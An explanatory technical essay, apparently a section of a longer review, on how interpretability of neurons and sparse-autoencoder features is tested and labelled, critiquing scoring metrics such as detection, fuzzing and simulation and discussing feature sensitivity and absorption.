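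One objection is that the top examples are unfair preparation, because a unit may respond to different things at the top of its range and further down. Zimmermann and colleagues reply that the activations have a single peak and taper off smoothly, but this doesn't rule out a unit responding to different things at different levels. The imaginary news neuron from the last section also has a single-peaked distribution, although its top examples are about business and most of its texts are about technology. For anyone who relies on top examples, the conclusion is the same either way, since those examples did not prepare viewers for images only slightly less extreme.

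### Right answers by elimination

The two GoogLeNet experiments are now mainly of historical interest. Researchers have largely moved from single channels to SAE features, and a newer control experiment casts doubt on the scores. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the forced-choice test on two of the nine models but replaced the strongest examples with images from the middle of the activation range, which carry almost no information about the unit. Viewers' scores should have dropped to 50%, but they were 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32.

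Viewers could use the weakest examples, which were still on the screen, to rule out an answer. If those examples all show corn, a query photograph of corn is probably the wrong choice. Borowski and colleagues' test without examples could not reveal this shortcut because it removed the weakest examples too.

In the original test, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract each model's new baseline and find that the ranking reverses, with gains of about 23 points for ResNet-50 and 26 for ViT-B/32. But subtracting the baseline assumes that elimination helps just as much when the viewer also has good examples. If we instead compare the share of baseline errors that the good examples removed, the models are nearly tied, at 57.5% and 56.9%. The control therefore casts doubt on the original ranking but doesn't establish the reverse.

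### Newer tests for SAE features

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks. Viewers saw nine photographs that strongly activated an SAE feature, with heatmaps showing where it was active, and one synthetic image. In the first task, they clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. A click scored 50 if the heatmap value there was average for the photograph, rising to 100 for the highest value. In the second task, they described the feature in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

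They compared six image models, using 13,400 responses from 377 people. Features of a ViT-B trained on labelled images had the highest click score, 86. Those of DINOv2, a newer model trained without labels, had the lowest, 71, and viewers also agreed least about how to describe them. Yet viewers were most confident about DINOv2's features, with an average rating of 3.68, so ranking the models by confidence would have put DINOv2 first.

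Viewers who have to click can't answer by elimination, but they also never have to recognise that a feature is absent, because Colin and colleagues chose each query photograph for the feature's importance to the model's prediction on it. Someone who thought that a feature for dogs' ears responded to all animals' ears would lose no points. Viewers who ignored the examples and clicked on the main object might also score far above 50, much as the simple rule about uncovered objects did in the 2021 experiment.

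*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) uses an odd-one-out test for text. A viewer sees five 32-token snippets, four of which activate a feature, and picks the one that doesn't, called the intruder. The four activating snippets come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range. Highlighting marks the active tokens in those four and random tokens in the intruder. A viewer who guesses at random would be right 20% of the time.

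Paulo and Belrose took the test on 56 features of SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. They averaged 65% overall and 78% on snippets from the top of the activation range. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Language models' scores on the same test correlated with the human scores at 0.85. Unlike a display of top examples, the test covers the whole range of activations, but it is lenient. The intruder comes from unrelated text, so the viewer may need only a rough idea of what the other four snippets have in common.

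In a harder version, all five snippets activated the feature, but one came from a different tenth of its activation range. When one weak snippet was mixed with four of the strongest, a language model found it 51% of the time. It did worse than guessing when it had to find a strong snippet among weak ones, succeeding only about 13% of the time. Perhaps the weak snippets were so varied that a clear case of the feature looked like the most typical of the five.

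### When viewers believe the explanation

A prototype display is also meant to help people judge whether the network's answer is right. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 50 crowd workers per experiment. The workers saw a photograph of a bird and the prototypes ProtoPNet had matched to it, without species names. They accepted 73.2% of the network's correct predictions, but also 53.6% of its incorrect ones. For ProtoTree, the figures were 66.0% and 62.8%.

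Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to find support for a claim one has already been given. The prototypes did little to expose errors, but they may not have created the trust. The study had no condition with meaningless prototypes, and someone who assumes that bird classifiers are usually right would also accept most wrong predictions.

In their second task, viewers could not simply agree with every explanation, because they had to compare the explanations for four predictions and pick the correct prediction. On photographs that the network had classified correctly, viewers were right 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing. This agrees with Ma and colleagues' later experiment, in which viewers who saw one patch per prototype could hardly tell which of two species the network had chosen.

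Viewers also rated how similar the matched patches looked. For ProtoTree, the correlation between their ratings and the network's scores was 0.06. For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues looked for a negative rank correlation and found −0.25 (p = 0.49) and −0.52 (p = 0.12) in the two tasks, neither significant. But those p-values are what one would get from only ten data points, and a sample that small could miss even fairly strong agreement. The evidence of a mismatch is therefore much better for ProtoTree.

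*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises this design. It argues that people are unreliable when they rate vague qualities on fine scales, and that hiding the similarity scores and sorting the prototypes by class misrepresents how the networks decide. The point about ratings is fair, but hiding the scores seems right for a test of the pictures, because viewers who saw the scores could pick the explanation with the highest numbers and ignore the patches.

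### Examples written for a given direction

Searching a corpus can only find existing texts. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* instead trains a language model to write examples for any direction. The method is called activation inversion because it goes from an internal vector back to a text.

The writer starts as a copy of the model under study, Qwen3.6-27B, and receives the direction as an extra input. It is first trained on pairs of directions and corpus texts. Reinforcement learning then rewards it when the original model's representation of its text has a high cosine similarity with the direction. Anyone can check a generated example by running it through the original model.

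The researchers tested this on 512 SAE features held out from training. The best of eight generated texts activated the feature 89% of the time and exceeded the corpus maximum 31% of the time. For the rarest quarter of features, the best text activated the feature only 62% of the time, compared with 97% or more for the rest.

The generated texts were stronger examples than the corpus texts, but they led to less useful descriptions. The researchers gave a language model 16 examples of each feature, had it write a description, and measured how well a judge could use the description to predict which other corpus texts activate the feature. Descriptions based on corpus texts scored 81.0%, while those based on generated texts scored 68.0% because they were too narrow. With them, the judge correctly rejected 99% of the texts that do not activate the feature but recognised only 38% of those that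 do, compared with 71% for the corpus descriptions.

For example, one feature's strongest corpus text had an activation of 15.71, and its strongest generated text reached 16.98. The top generated texts were nearly all variations on one sentence, in which an analysis identifies dozens of known compounds. The corpus texts reported genes for various diseases, the target of a cancer drug and new genetic variants. Given the generated texts, the language model described the feature as a template about computational analyses and compounds, and that description scored 62%. Its description based on the corpus texts, words for scientific discoveries in general, scored 88%.

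Suppose that reporting a discovery adds 10 to this feature's activation, mentioning compounds adds 3, and the word "dozens" adds another 3. A writer who wants the highest activation will put all three into every text, so the reader can't tell which of them are needed to activate the feature. A corpus text that reports a discovery without mentioning compounds or "dozens" has an activation of only 10, but it is more informative because it shows that the other two aren't needed.

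Picking the 16 most varied of 64 generated texts raised the score only to 69.4%, probably because all 64 texts for a feature tend to show the same aspect of it. The comparison also somewhat favours the corpus examples, because the judge predicted activations on corpus texts and the corpus examples were about twice as long in total.

Corpus examples can also make a description too narrow. Another feature responds to the word "perpetuate". In the corpus, the word mostly appears in texts about stereotypes and conflicts, and the description based on those texts included their negative tone. It scored 72%. The description based on generated texts, which were about earthquakes and future generations, scored 88%. The researchers selected this feature as a best case for their method.

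The example that activates most strongly may not be the clearest one. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) describes synthetic images made to raise a model's predicted activation of a brain region that responds to faces. The image that looked most like a face did not have the highest activation.

Generated texts did much better when the task was to identify a steering vector, a direction researchers add to a model's representations to push its output towards a concept. A language model shown eight generated texts picked the right concept from a list of ten 95.8% of the time, compared with 61.4% when shown eight corpus texts. Narrow examples do little harm in this task, because a text about one kind of discovery is enough to pick "scientific discoveries" from a list. They do more harm when the reader has to predict everything else that activates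 the vector.

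## Writing a label from examples and scoring it

A neuron dictionary such as Neuronpedia has too many features for anyone to read the examples for each one. People search for features by typing words, so every feature needs a label, which in practice a language model has to write. Someone who finds a feature through its label may never open the examples, so an error in the label can do more harm than an odd example.

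### From examples to a label

Paulo and colleagues built an open-source pipeline for this, which works as follows:

1. Run the model on a corpus and record each feature's activations.
2. For each feature, pick short snippets on which it is active.
3. Put markers around the active tokens and list their activations after the snippet. A sample in the prompt marks the idiom "over the moon" and gives its three words activations of 5, 6 and 9.
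4. Ask a language model, here Llama 3.1 70B, for a short description of the pattern.
5. Give a language model the description without the snippets, and test how well this judge predicts the feature's activity on other texts.

The choice of snippets affects how well a label scores. Random snippets do better on average, but for one feature about food and leftovers, the label from random snippets scored 54% in the final test and the label from top snippets scored 89%. The labelling model's instructions call for a short label, forbid lists of possible interpretations, and allow the model to ignore uninformative examples. A feature with two unrelated uses will therefore tend to get a label for one of them, or a vague phrase that covers both.

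Other neuron dictionaries use similar methods with different models. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini wrote Neuronpedia's default labels for the features it studied, and the site also provides labels from stronger models. Neuronpedia's labels can be poor. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) checked 200 random Neuronpedia features by hand, all from an SAE with 262,000 features for the language model Gemma 3 27B. The top examples had no coherent pattern for 155 of them. The label was accurate for 23 of the other 45, so only 11.5% of the 200 features had both a clear pattern and a correct label. These features come from one layer of one very large SAE, and smaller ones may do better, but the result is a good reason to check a dictionary's label before citing it.

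### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Three scores are in common use. All of them compare a judge's predictions with activations measured in the model.

- *Simulation* comes from work by Bills and colleagues at OpenAI in 2023, who had GPT-4 label the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2. The judge reads the label and a text, and predicts how strongly the neuron is active on each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and the measured activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they are unrelated.
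- *Detection* ignores tokens. The judge reads the label and five shuffled snippets, and answers 1 or 0 for each, depending on whether the feature should be active anywhere in it. Paulo and colleagues use 100 active snippets, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 inactive ones. The score is the share of correct answers.
- *Fuzzing* gives the judge snippets in which some tokens carry markers, and asks whether every marked token fits the label. Suppose the label is about positions in American football. A snippet with "tight end" marked is correct. A snippet about coaches with "about" and "men" marked is not.

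Detection tests whether the label describes the right texts, and fuzzing tests whether it describes the right tokens. Simulation tests whether the label also predicts where in a text the feature is active and how strongly. It is also by far the most expensive method. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B costs about $590 by detection, $680 by fuzzing, and between $3,600 and $18,700 by simulation.

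The same label can score well on one test and badly on another. One feature of Gemma 2 9B is mostly active on the word "is" in sentences like "This is needed because". Its label, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. The judge recognised a highlighted "is" as the right sort of word, but nearly every text contains such a verb, so the label didn't help it tell texts apart. Another feature's label, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because accepting a highlighted address is much easier than identifying which part of it activates the feature.

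Across 800 labels, simulation scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing scores but only 0.44 with detection scores. Paulo and colleagues also had people rate how well 81 labels fitted particular texts. Fuzzing agreed best with these ratings (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). But the raters considered one text at a time, so their ratings are probably weak evidence of whether a label also fits thousands of texts that it shouldn't.

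### A label that is 93% accurate and usually wrong

Suppose a feature is active in 1,000 of 100,000 texts. Its label fits 5,000 texts, and 900 of those activate the feature.

A detection test takes 100 active and 100 inactive texts. A judge who applies the label perfectly will accept 90 of the active ones. The label also fits 4,100 of the 99,000 inactive texts, or 4.1%, so the judge will wrongly accept about four of the 100 inactive texts in the test. That makes about 186 correct answers out of 200, or 93%.

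Suppose someone collects all 5,000 texts in the corpus that the label fits. The feature is active in only 900 of them, or 18%. This differs so much from the test's figure because the test has equal numbers of active and inactive texts, while the corpus has 99 inactive texts for every active one. Relative to correct hits, false alarms are therefore 99 times rarer in the test than in the corpus.

The share of active texts that the label fits is called its recall (90% here), and the share of fitting texts that are active is its precision (18%). If r is the recall, f the share of inactive texts that the label wrongly fits, and p the share of all texts that are active, then

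precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p)).

Paulo and colleagues note that most features are active in less than 0.1% of their data. With p = 0.001 and the same r and f, the label would still score 93% on the balanced test, but its precision would be 2%.

Suppose the feature responds to treaties and we are choosing between three candidate labels. F1 is 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall). For the correlation, we treat both the feature and the label as 1 or 0 on each text.

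| Label | Texts it fits | Active among them | Balanced accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "formal writing" | 20,000 | 1,000 | 90% | 5% | 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| "legal texts" | 5,000 | 900 | 93% | 18% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| "peace treaties" | 600 | 600 | 80% | 100% | 60% | 0.75 | 0.77 |

On the balanced test, "peace treaties" scores lowest by ten points, and "formal writing" scores almost as high as "legal texts" even though it fits a fifth of the corpus. "Peace treaties" is far ahead on both F1 and the correlation. A pipeline that keeps the label with the best detection score will therefore tend to keep labels that are too broad.

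Putting the test's false alarms into the formula doesn't reliably fix this, because there are too few of them. The estimated precision would be 31% with two false alarms instead of four, and 13% with six. A better method is to have the judge read random texts from the corpus until it has accepted 100, then count how many of those are active. For "legal texts", the judge would have to read about 2,000 texts, and the precision estimate would have a standard error of about four percentage points. For a label that fits one text in a thousand, the judge would have to read about 100,000 texts.

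Simulation has a similar problem. To save money, researchers usually compute it on a top-and-random sample, which mixes texts with the highest activations and texts drawn at random. If the sample for the treaty feature has 25 of each, and the label "legal texts" fits all 25 top texts, the random texts will probably include no active text and one that the label wrongly fits. In that case, the correlation is 0.96 on the sample but 0.39 over the whole corpus.

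### Counterexamples

Random inactive texts also make the test too easy because they rarely include texts that an overly broad label would get wrong. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature of Gemma 2 2B that is active on locks in program code, which stop two processes from changing the same data at once, but not on "He turned the lock on the door." Suppose the label is only "the word lock", and one text in a thousand contains the word. A random sample of 100 inactive texts will then contain no lock of any kind about 90% of the time, and the label will score as well as one that specifies program code. Including a sentence about a door lock would show that the first label is too broad.

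George Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi proposed scoring with such counterexamples in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (2025). McCann's *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) credits them with identifying that detection scores are biased towards recall, and with the remedy of choosing inactive texts similar in meaning to the active ones. Paulo and colleagues suggest finding counterexamples using other features whose decoder vectors point in a similar direction.

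A label's score on counterexamples depends on how hard they are, so it doesn't measure the label's precision in ordinary text. A label that fails on half of a set of deliberately difficult sentences may rarely fail in the corpus. Such scores are useful for comparing two labels of the same feature on the same sentences.

### Which scores notice a bad label

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, used two tests to check 18 metrics for scoring labels. Both tests start with a concept that correctly describes a unit and a list of the inputs where that concept is present. The missing labels test removes a random half of the inputs from the list, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds random inputs until the list is twice as long, which imitates a label that is too broad. A usable metric should give both altered lists a lower score than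 the original.

A score counted as falling if it dropped by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. A metric passed if its score fell for more than 90% of units in both tests, on real units from vision and language models and on simulated ones. The table shows, for some of the metrics, the share of real units whose score fell.

| Metric | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
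| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fails |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fails |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | Fails |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | Fails |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fails |
| Correlation, uniform sample | 99.4% | 99.9% | Passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Passes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Passes |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% | Passes |
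| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Passes |

(AUC is the probability that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Intersection over union divides the number of texts that are both active and fitting by the number that are either.)

Rare features explain most of the failures. For example, a feature might be active in 100 of 100,000 texts, with a label that fits exactly those 100. Adding 100 wrong texts to the label's matches halves its precision and lowers F1 from 1 to 0.67. But the wrong texts are only 0.1% of the inactive ones, so balanced accuracy drops from 100% to 99.95%, which is too small a change to count.

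Oikarinen and colleagues present these tests as a minimum. Cosine similarity, for example, passes them but is very sensitive to a unit's average activation. They also tried the metrics on units whose correct concept they knew, such as the output neurons of a classifier. Correlation on a uniform sample scored highest, at 0.88, where 1 means that every correct label outscored every incorrect one. On a top-and-random sample, correlation scored 0.66.

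The standard detection score estimates balanced accuracy, so it is one of the metrics that fail. Switching to F1 doesn't help unless the sample changes too. The label "legal texts" has an F1 of 0.93 on the 200 texts of the balanced test, but 0.30 in the corpus.

### One label, many features

Even a label with perfect precision and recall may not tell a reader which feature it belongs to. McCann calls this descriptive collision and measured it in a public set of 722 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that experts had labelled by hand. The set has only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features share theirs with at least one other feature. For example, 101 features have the label "plural nouns".

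McCann also expresses this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that splits the possibilities in half. Picking one feature out of 722 takes 9.50 bits. If n features share a label, reading the label leaves log₂ n bits missing. The average over all features is 2.85 missing bits, enough to choose among about seven equally likely features. The label "plural nouns" alone accounts for 0.93 of that average.

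The 82.1% probably overstates how often a user would be confused. The 101 "plural nouns" features come from 18 different places in two models, and the same label may well be right for a feature in layer 3 and another in layer 10. Each dictionary page also shows which model and layer the feature comes from. The experts had concentrated on a narrow range of grammatical features, so the same words were bound to recur. However, McCann counted only identical labels, so "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) count as different. The clearest cases of confusing labels are repeats within one place, such as ten features called "she" and nine called "he".

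The experts often knew more about a feature than they put in its label. In separate notes, they described various features labeled "plural nouns" as active in algebra, in scientific texts or in several languages. A dictionary that stores only the short label loses these distinctions.

Detection scores can't reveal a collision, because they test each label against one feature at a time. If "plural nouns" predicts the activity of 20 features equally well, it gets the same good score 20 times. McCann proposes *discrimination scoring* instead:

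1. Find the features most similar to the one in question. Similarity here is the number of texts that activate both features divided by the number that activate either. McCann suggests taking the top eight.
2. For each of these neighbours, draw four pairs of texts. One text in each pair activates the feature but not the neighbour, and the other activates the neighbour but not the feature.
3. Show the judge the feature's label and have it rate, for each text separately, how likely the feature is to be active.
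4. Count how often the text that activates the feature gets the higher rating.

A label that fits both features equally well will score about 0.5. If a feature responds to plural nouns in algebra and its neighbour to plural nouns in recipes, "plural nouns" should score about 0.5 and "plural nouns in algebra" close to 1. The method does not cover cases where one feature is a special case of another. If every text that activates the algebra feature also activates a general plural feature, no text activates only the algebra feature, so there are no pairs to draw.

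McCann defined this score but did not run it or test labels written by language models, which he expects to collide more often than the experts' labels. He also suggests dividing a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label, which would take less work. This seems too crude, because it would divide the score of "plural nouns" by 101 even where the other features are in a different model, and adding one meaningless word to a label would avoid the penalty.

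He and colleagues did test automatic labels, with a different measure. They took 2,000 features from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, selected the 10% of pairs with the least similar decoder vectors, and calculated what share of these were also among the 10% of all pairs with the most similar labels. That share would be 10% if label similarity were unrelated to vector similarity. It was 15.9% for Neuronpedia's default labels and 6.7% for labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5. One pair had the default labels "Technical terms related to web development and design" and "Technical terms related to databases and software development". Labels this vague would raise the share. The measure doesn't cover features with similar vectors, where a reader most needs labels that differ.

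### Revising a label against fresh activations

In the pipeline described so far, the labelling model writes one label and gets no feedback on whether it was right. Several newer methods test the label's predictions on the model being studied, then revise the label.

Han and colleagues do this with SAGE, in which GPT-5 reads a feature's ten top examples and writes four hypotheses about it. For each hypothesis, GPT-5 writes a text that should activate the feature, runs it through the model, and checks the activation. It then accepts, rejects, or refines the hypothesis, or tries a different text. Finally, it combines the accepted hypotheses into one description, which may have several parts. Neuronpedia's label for one Qwen3-4B feature described English negative contractions with "n't". SAGE measured no activation on "won't" or "don't" and narrowed the label to the ending of "can't".

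The SAGE paper tests the method on 120 features, ten from each of four layers in three models. To measure *generative accuracy*, a language model writes new texts from the label alone, and the score is the share of those texts that reach at least half the highest activation in the top examples. Averaged over the twelve layers, this score was 0.30 for Neuronpedia's labels and 0.59 for SAGE's. A simulation score on existing texts with high, medium and low activations rose less, from 0.64 to 0.71. GPT-5 wrote both sets of labels, so the gains come from the procedure rather than a better model, though ten features per layer is a small sample.

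The difference between the two gains is not surprising. Texts written from a label are roughly a sample of the texts that the label fits, so generative accuracy mostly measures precision. In the treaty example, "peace treaties" would score near 100% although it misses 40% of the active texts. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that tests on generated texts cannot show what a label leaves out. SAGE's better simulation scores show that its labels did not improve merely by becoming narrower. These scores are also a better guide than generative accuracy to how much the labels improved.

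In SAEExplainer, He and colleagues use the same kind of feedback to train a labelling model. They insert a feature's decoder vector into a language model's internal representations and first train the model to reproduce Neuronpedia's labels. The trained model then writes six candidate labels for each new feature. Another language model writes four texts from each candidate, and the candidate's score is the feature's highest activation on any of the four. Further training makes high-scoring labels more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The researchers run this stage twice.

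SAEExplainer's best example is a feature of Gemma 2 9B that Neuronpedia labels as "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A text written from that label, about a button in an HTML template, had an activation of zero. SAEExplainer's label names the programming language Dart and several of its components, and a text written from it reached 135.5, well above the 80.6 that Neuronpedia lists as the feature's maximum. The first result shows that the old label is too broad. The second shows only that certain names from Dart code activate the feature, since the new label quotes those names and the text repeats them. It doesn't show that the label covers everything else that activates the feature.

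Averaged over six layers in three models, with 300 features in each, generative accuracy was as follows:

| Labels | Generative accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, default | 27% |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-5 | 41% |
| Neuronpedia, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43% |
| SAEExplainer | 49% |

Asking a stronger model once gives most of the improvement over the default labels. The feedback adds about six more points on the measure most similar to what the training rewards. When He and colleagues let the system choose from ten candidates instead of two, generative accuracy rose, but the labels got worse at describing the feature's effect on the model's output. They suggest that picking the label with the highest activation narrows its meaning.

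They also had three annotators each read labels for 50 features and choose which of two similar texts activated each feature. On average, the annotators were right for 31.0 features with the default labels, 40.7 with Claude's and 43.7 with SAEExplainer's, where guessing would give 25. The improvement over the default labels is large, but with only 50 features, SAEExplainer's three-point lead over Claude's could be due to chance. This test, too, would have penalized overly narrow labels only slightly, because the correct text always had a high activation.

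*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system of cooperating language models that revises a label up to four times. For each version, the system writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 that should not, then computes seven metrics. It ranks the original label and its revisions by their average position across those metrics. In one case, the original label was about expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting, and all four revisions added that the texts were in informal French.

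A revised label came first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each ranking contained one original and four revisions. If all five were equally good and varied independently, a revision would come first 80% of the time. If the four revisions were nearly identical, as in the French case, and no better than the original, a revision would come first closer to 50% of the time, and 79% would be a real improvement. We can't tell from the published figures which case is closer to the truth, but a direct comparison between the original and the last revision would have shown it.

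At least one of the seven metrics also seems to favor worse labels. In the paper's version of fuzzing, the system highlights one or two random tokens in an active text and asks a language model whether those tokens caused the activation. A "yes" raises the label's score. Random tokens usually aren't the cause, so a vague label that seems to fit any token can score higher than an exact one.

SAEVerbalizer also reads a label directly from a feature's decoder vector, but it gets no feedback from activations. Meng and colleagues trained it on up to 48,000 Neuronpedia labels that a language model had judged to match their examples. For unseen features that had passed the same kind of filter, its labels agreed with Neuronpedia's 52% of the time, and 56% of the time on a more strictly filtered set. Before training, the same language model's labels agreed only 1% to 2% of the time. Once trained,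 SAEVerbalizer needs no corpus search, so applying it to a new SAE takes little compute.

Agreement with Neuronpedia is a poor measure of whether these labels are right, though. Neuronpedia labels one feature "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while SAEVerbalizer labels it "forever", and the most active token in the feature's examples is always "forever". SAEVerbalizer's label seems better, but a score based on agreement can't reflect that. SAEVerbalizer was also trained on one-pass labels, so it may have learned to imitate them, including their vagueness. Its labels need the same tests on fresh text as any others.

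### Language models as judges

A label's score depends partly on the judge. When Paulo and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for simulation instead of Llama 3.1 70B, scores were higher on average, and detection and fuzzing scores were lower with smaller judges. Scores from two publications are therefore comparable only if they used the same judge.

Detection, fuzzing and simulation compare the judge's answers with activations measured in the model, so a judge that misreads a label usually lowers the label's score. In one of Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's metrics, a language model instead rates how well a label captures the top examples, and nothing corrects that rating if the judge and the labelling model favour the same plausible phrases. SAGE carries a similar risk because a single model, GPT-5, wrote the hypotheses, designed the tests and interpreted the results. SAGE also measures activations,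 which limits the resulting errors, but only on the texts that GPT-5 chose to test.

For rare features, even a very good judge can make a correct label look bad. Suppose a feature is active in 100 of 100,000 texts and its label fits exactly those. A judge that accepts all 100, but also wrongly accepts 1% of the others, will accept 1,099 texts, so the label's precision will appear to be about 9%. Someone should read a sample of the texts that the judge accepted but where the feature was inactive. If the label fits them, it is too broad. If it doesn't, the judge was wrong and the label may be fine.

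## Telling a faulty label from a faulty feature

When a feature stays inactive on a clear instance of the concept its label names, the label may be wrong, or the feature may cover only part of that concept. The difference matters because a wrong label can simply be rewritten, while changing what a feature covers usually means retraining the SAE.

### Why examples can't settle it

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that is active on "Tom", but only after "Hello". If "Tom" never occurs anywhere else in the corpus, the label will probably be just "Tom" and will get a perfect score. The label is still too broad, and changing it to "Tom after Hello" would fix it.

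Another feature might be active on "Tom" almost everywhere but not in "Tom Sawyer", because a separate feature for the novel is active there. In the same corpus, it would have the same examples, label and perfect score. This time "Tom" is a reasonable label, and the fault is in the feature, which misses the name in "Tom Sawyer". A list of examples can't distinguish the two features, because it contains only texts on which both are active.

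One could always add a feature's exceptions to its label. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such feature as "starts with S (except for short/small)". That label is accurate, but the exceptions follow no rule, and the model may well treat "short" as a word that starts with S. If it does, the fault is in the feature. Finding out requires evidence about how the model represents "short", which more examples of the feature can't provide.

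*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* informally checks how often labels and features disagree. Language models turned some of the labels into search patterns, and about half of the patterns matched their feature's activations almost perfectly. The rest matched too many texts, to varying degrees. The paper attributes this to the labels, but a good label would give the same result if its feature failed to activate on some of the texts the label describes.

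### A sensitivity test that needs no label

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, take the label out of the test. A feature's sensitivity is the share of inputs resembling its examples that activate it, and they estimate it as follows:

1. Run 2 million tokens of text through the model and collect 15 snippets that activate the feature. Ten have the highest activations, and the other five come from a random draw that favours higher activations. Each snippet contains the active token and ten tokens on either side.
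2. Show the snippets to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, with the active tokens marked. Ask it for ten new texts that keep whatever the examples share and vary only in the ways the examples vary.
3. Run the new texts through the original model and count how many activate the feature. Seven out of ten gives a sensitivity of 0.7.

In early trials, adding a label to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because many labels were too general.

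The main experiment used an SAE with about a million features for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Most of the features tested had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less. Across all the features tested, the correlation between label score and sensitivity was only 0.24.

Ten texts give only a rough estimate of a feature's sensitivity. If the texts succeed or fail independently, a feature with a true sensitivity of 0.7 will score 0.5 or less about 15% of the time, so some of the 82 features that scored in that range probably have a true sensitivity above 0.5. The same feature will score 0.2 or less only about once in 600 tries, so the 23 features that scored that low are much less likely to be there by chance.

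Some texts might have failed to activate a feature because the language model imitated its examples badly. Annotators checked this by comparing 102 texts with the examples of features whose labels scored well, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate the feature "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of real examples. They rated every text written for some other feature "unrelated" or "weakly related". With only 24 real examples, the two percentages could easily have differed by ten points through chance, but bad imitations don't explain most of the failures.

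The test still depends on someone's idea of what the examples have in common. A language model would detect the pattern if every snippet said "Hello Tom". But if the shared condition were subtler, both the language model and the annotators might miss it, and a feature that reliably tracked something narrow would then look insensitive.

A smaller problem is that in about 30% of the new texts, the word meant to activate the feature had five or fewer tokens before it, and failures were more common in those texts. Eight features had good labels but a sensitivity of zero, and the word's early position may explain three of them.

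### What the filtering leaves out

Tian and colleagues tested only features that passed two filters. The first required 15 activating snippets in 2 million tokens, which removes rare features. The second required that at least 90% of a feature's own snippets still activate it after being shortened, which removes features that depend on longer passages. Without the second filter, a feature could fail just because the new texts were short.

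Of 10,000 features sampled from the large SAE, 2,061 passed. The finding that 6% of well-labelled features have a sensitivity of 0.5 or less therefore applies only to fairly common features that need little context. The 79% that did not pass may be more or less sensitive.

Average sensitivity fell as SAEs grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. The filters removed 51% of features from the smaller SAEs and 79% from the largest, so the averages cover different portions of each SAE. But the trend persisted when Tian and colleagues changed the second filter's cutoff and when they adjusted for how often features were active. It also appeared in smaller SAEs of seven different designs.

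### Feature absorption and the word "short"

The best-understood cause of such holes is feature absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied it in *A is for Absorption* using the first letters of words, which anyone can check. For each letter, they trained a probe, a simple linear classifier that predicts from the model's internal representation whether a word starts with that letter. The weights of the probe for S, for example, give a direction for "starts with S", and they looked for the SAE feature closest to that direction.

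In layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, that was feature 6510, which had an F1 of 0.81 as a detector of words that start with S. This is the feature from the introduction that does not activate on "short". Feature 1085, which is specific to that word, activates instead.

To test whether the model still registered that "short" starts with S, the researchers prompted it to name the word's first letter and measured how far the score for S exceeded the average for the other letters. Setting feature 1085 to zero reduced this lead far more than removing any other feature. Feature 1085's decoder vector has a cosine of 0.12 with the S direction, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But its activation on "short" was about five times feature 6510's usual activation, so it added about as much of the S direction as feature 6510 normally would. When the researchers removed the S component from that decoder vector and repeated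 the test, the effect of zeroing the feature disappeared.

So the model does use "starts with S" on this word, but the information passes through a feature that a dictionary would label "short". Feature 6510 is labeled correctly but fails to activate on this word.

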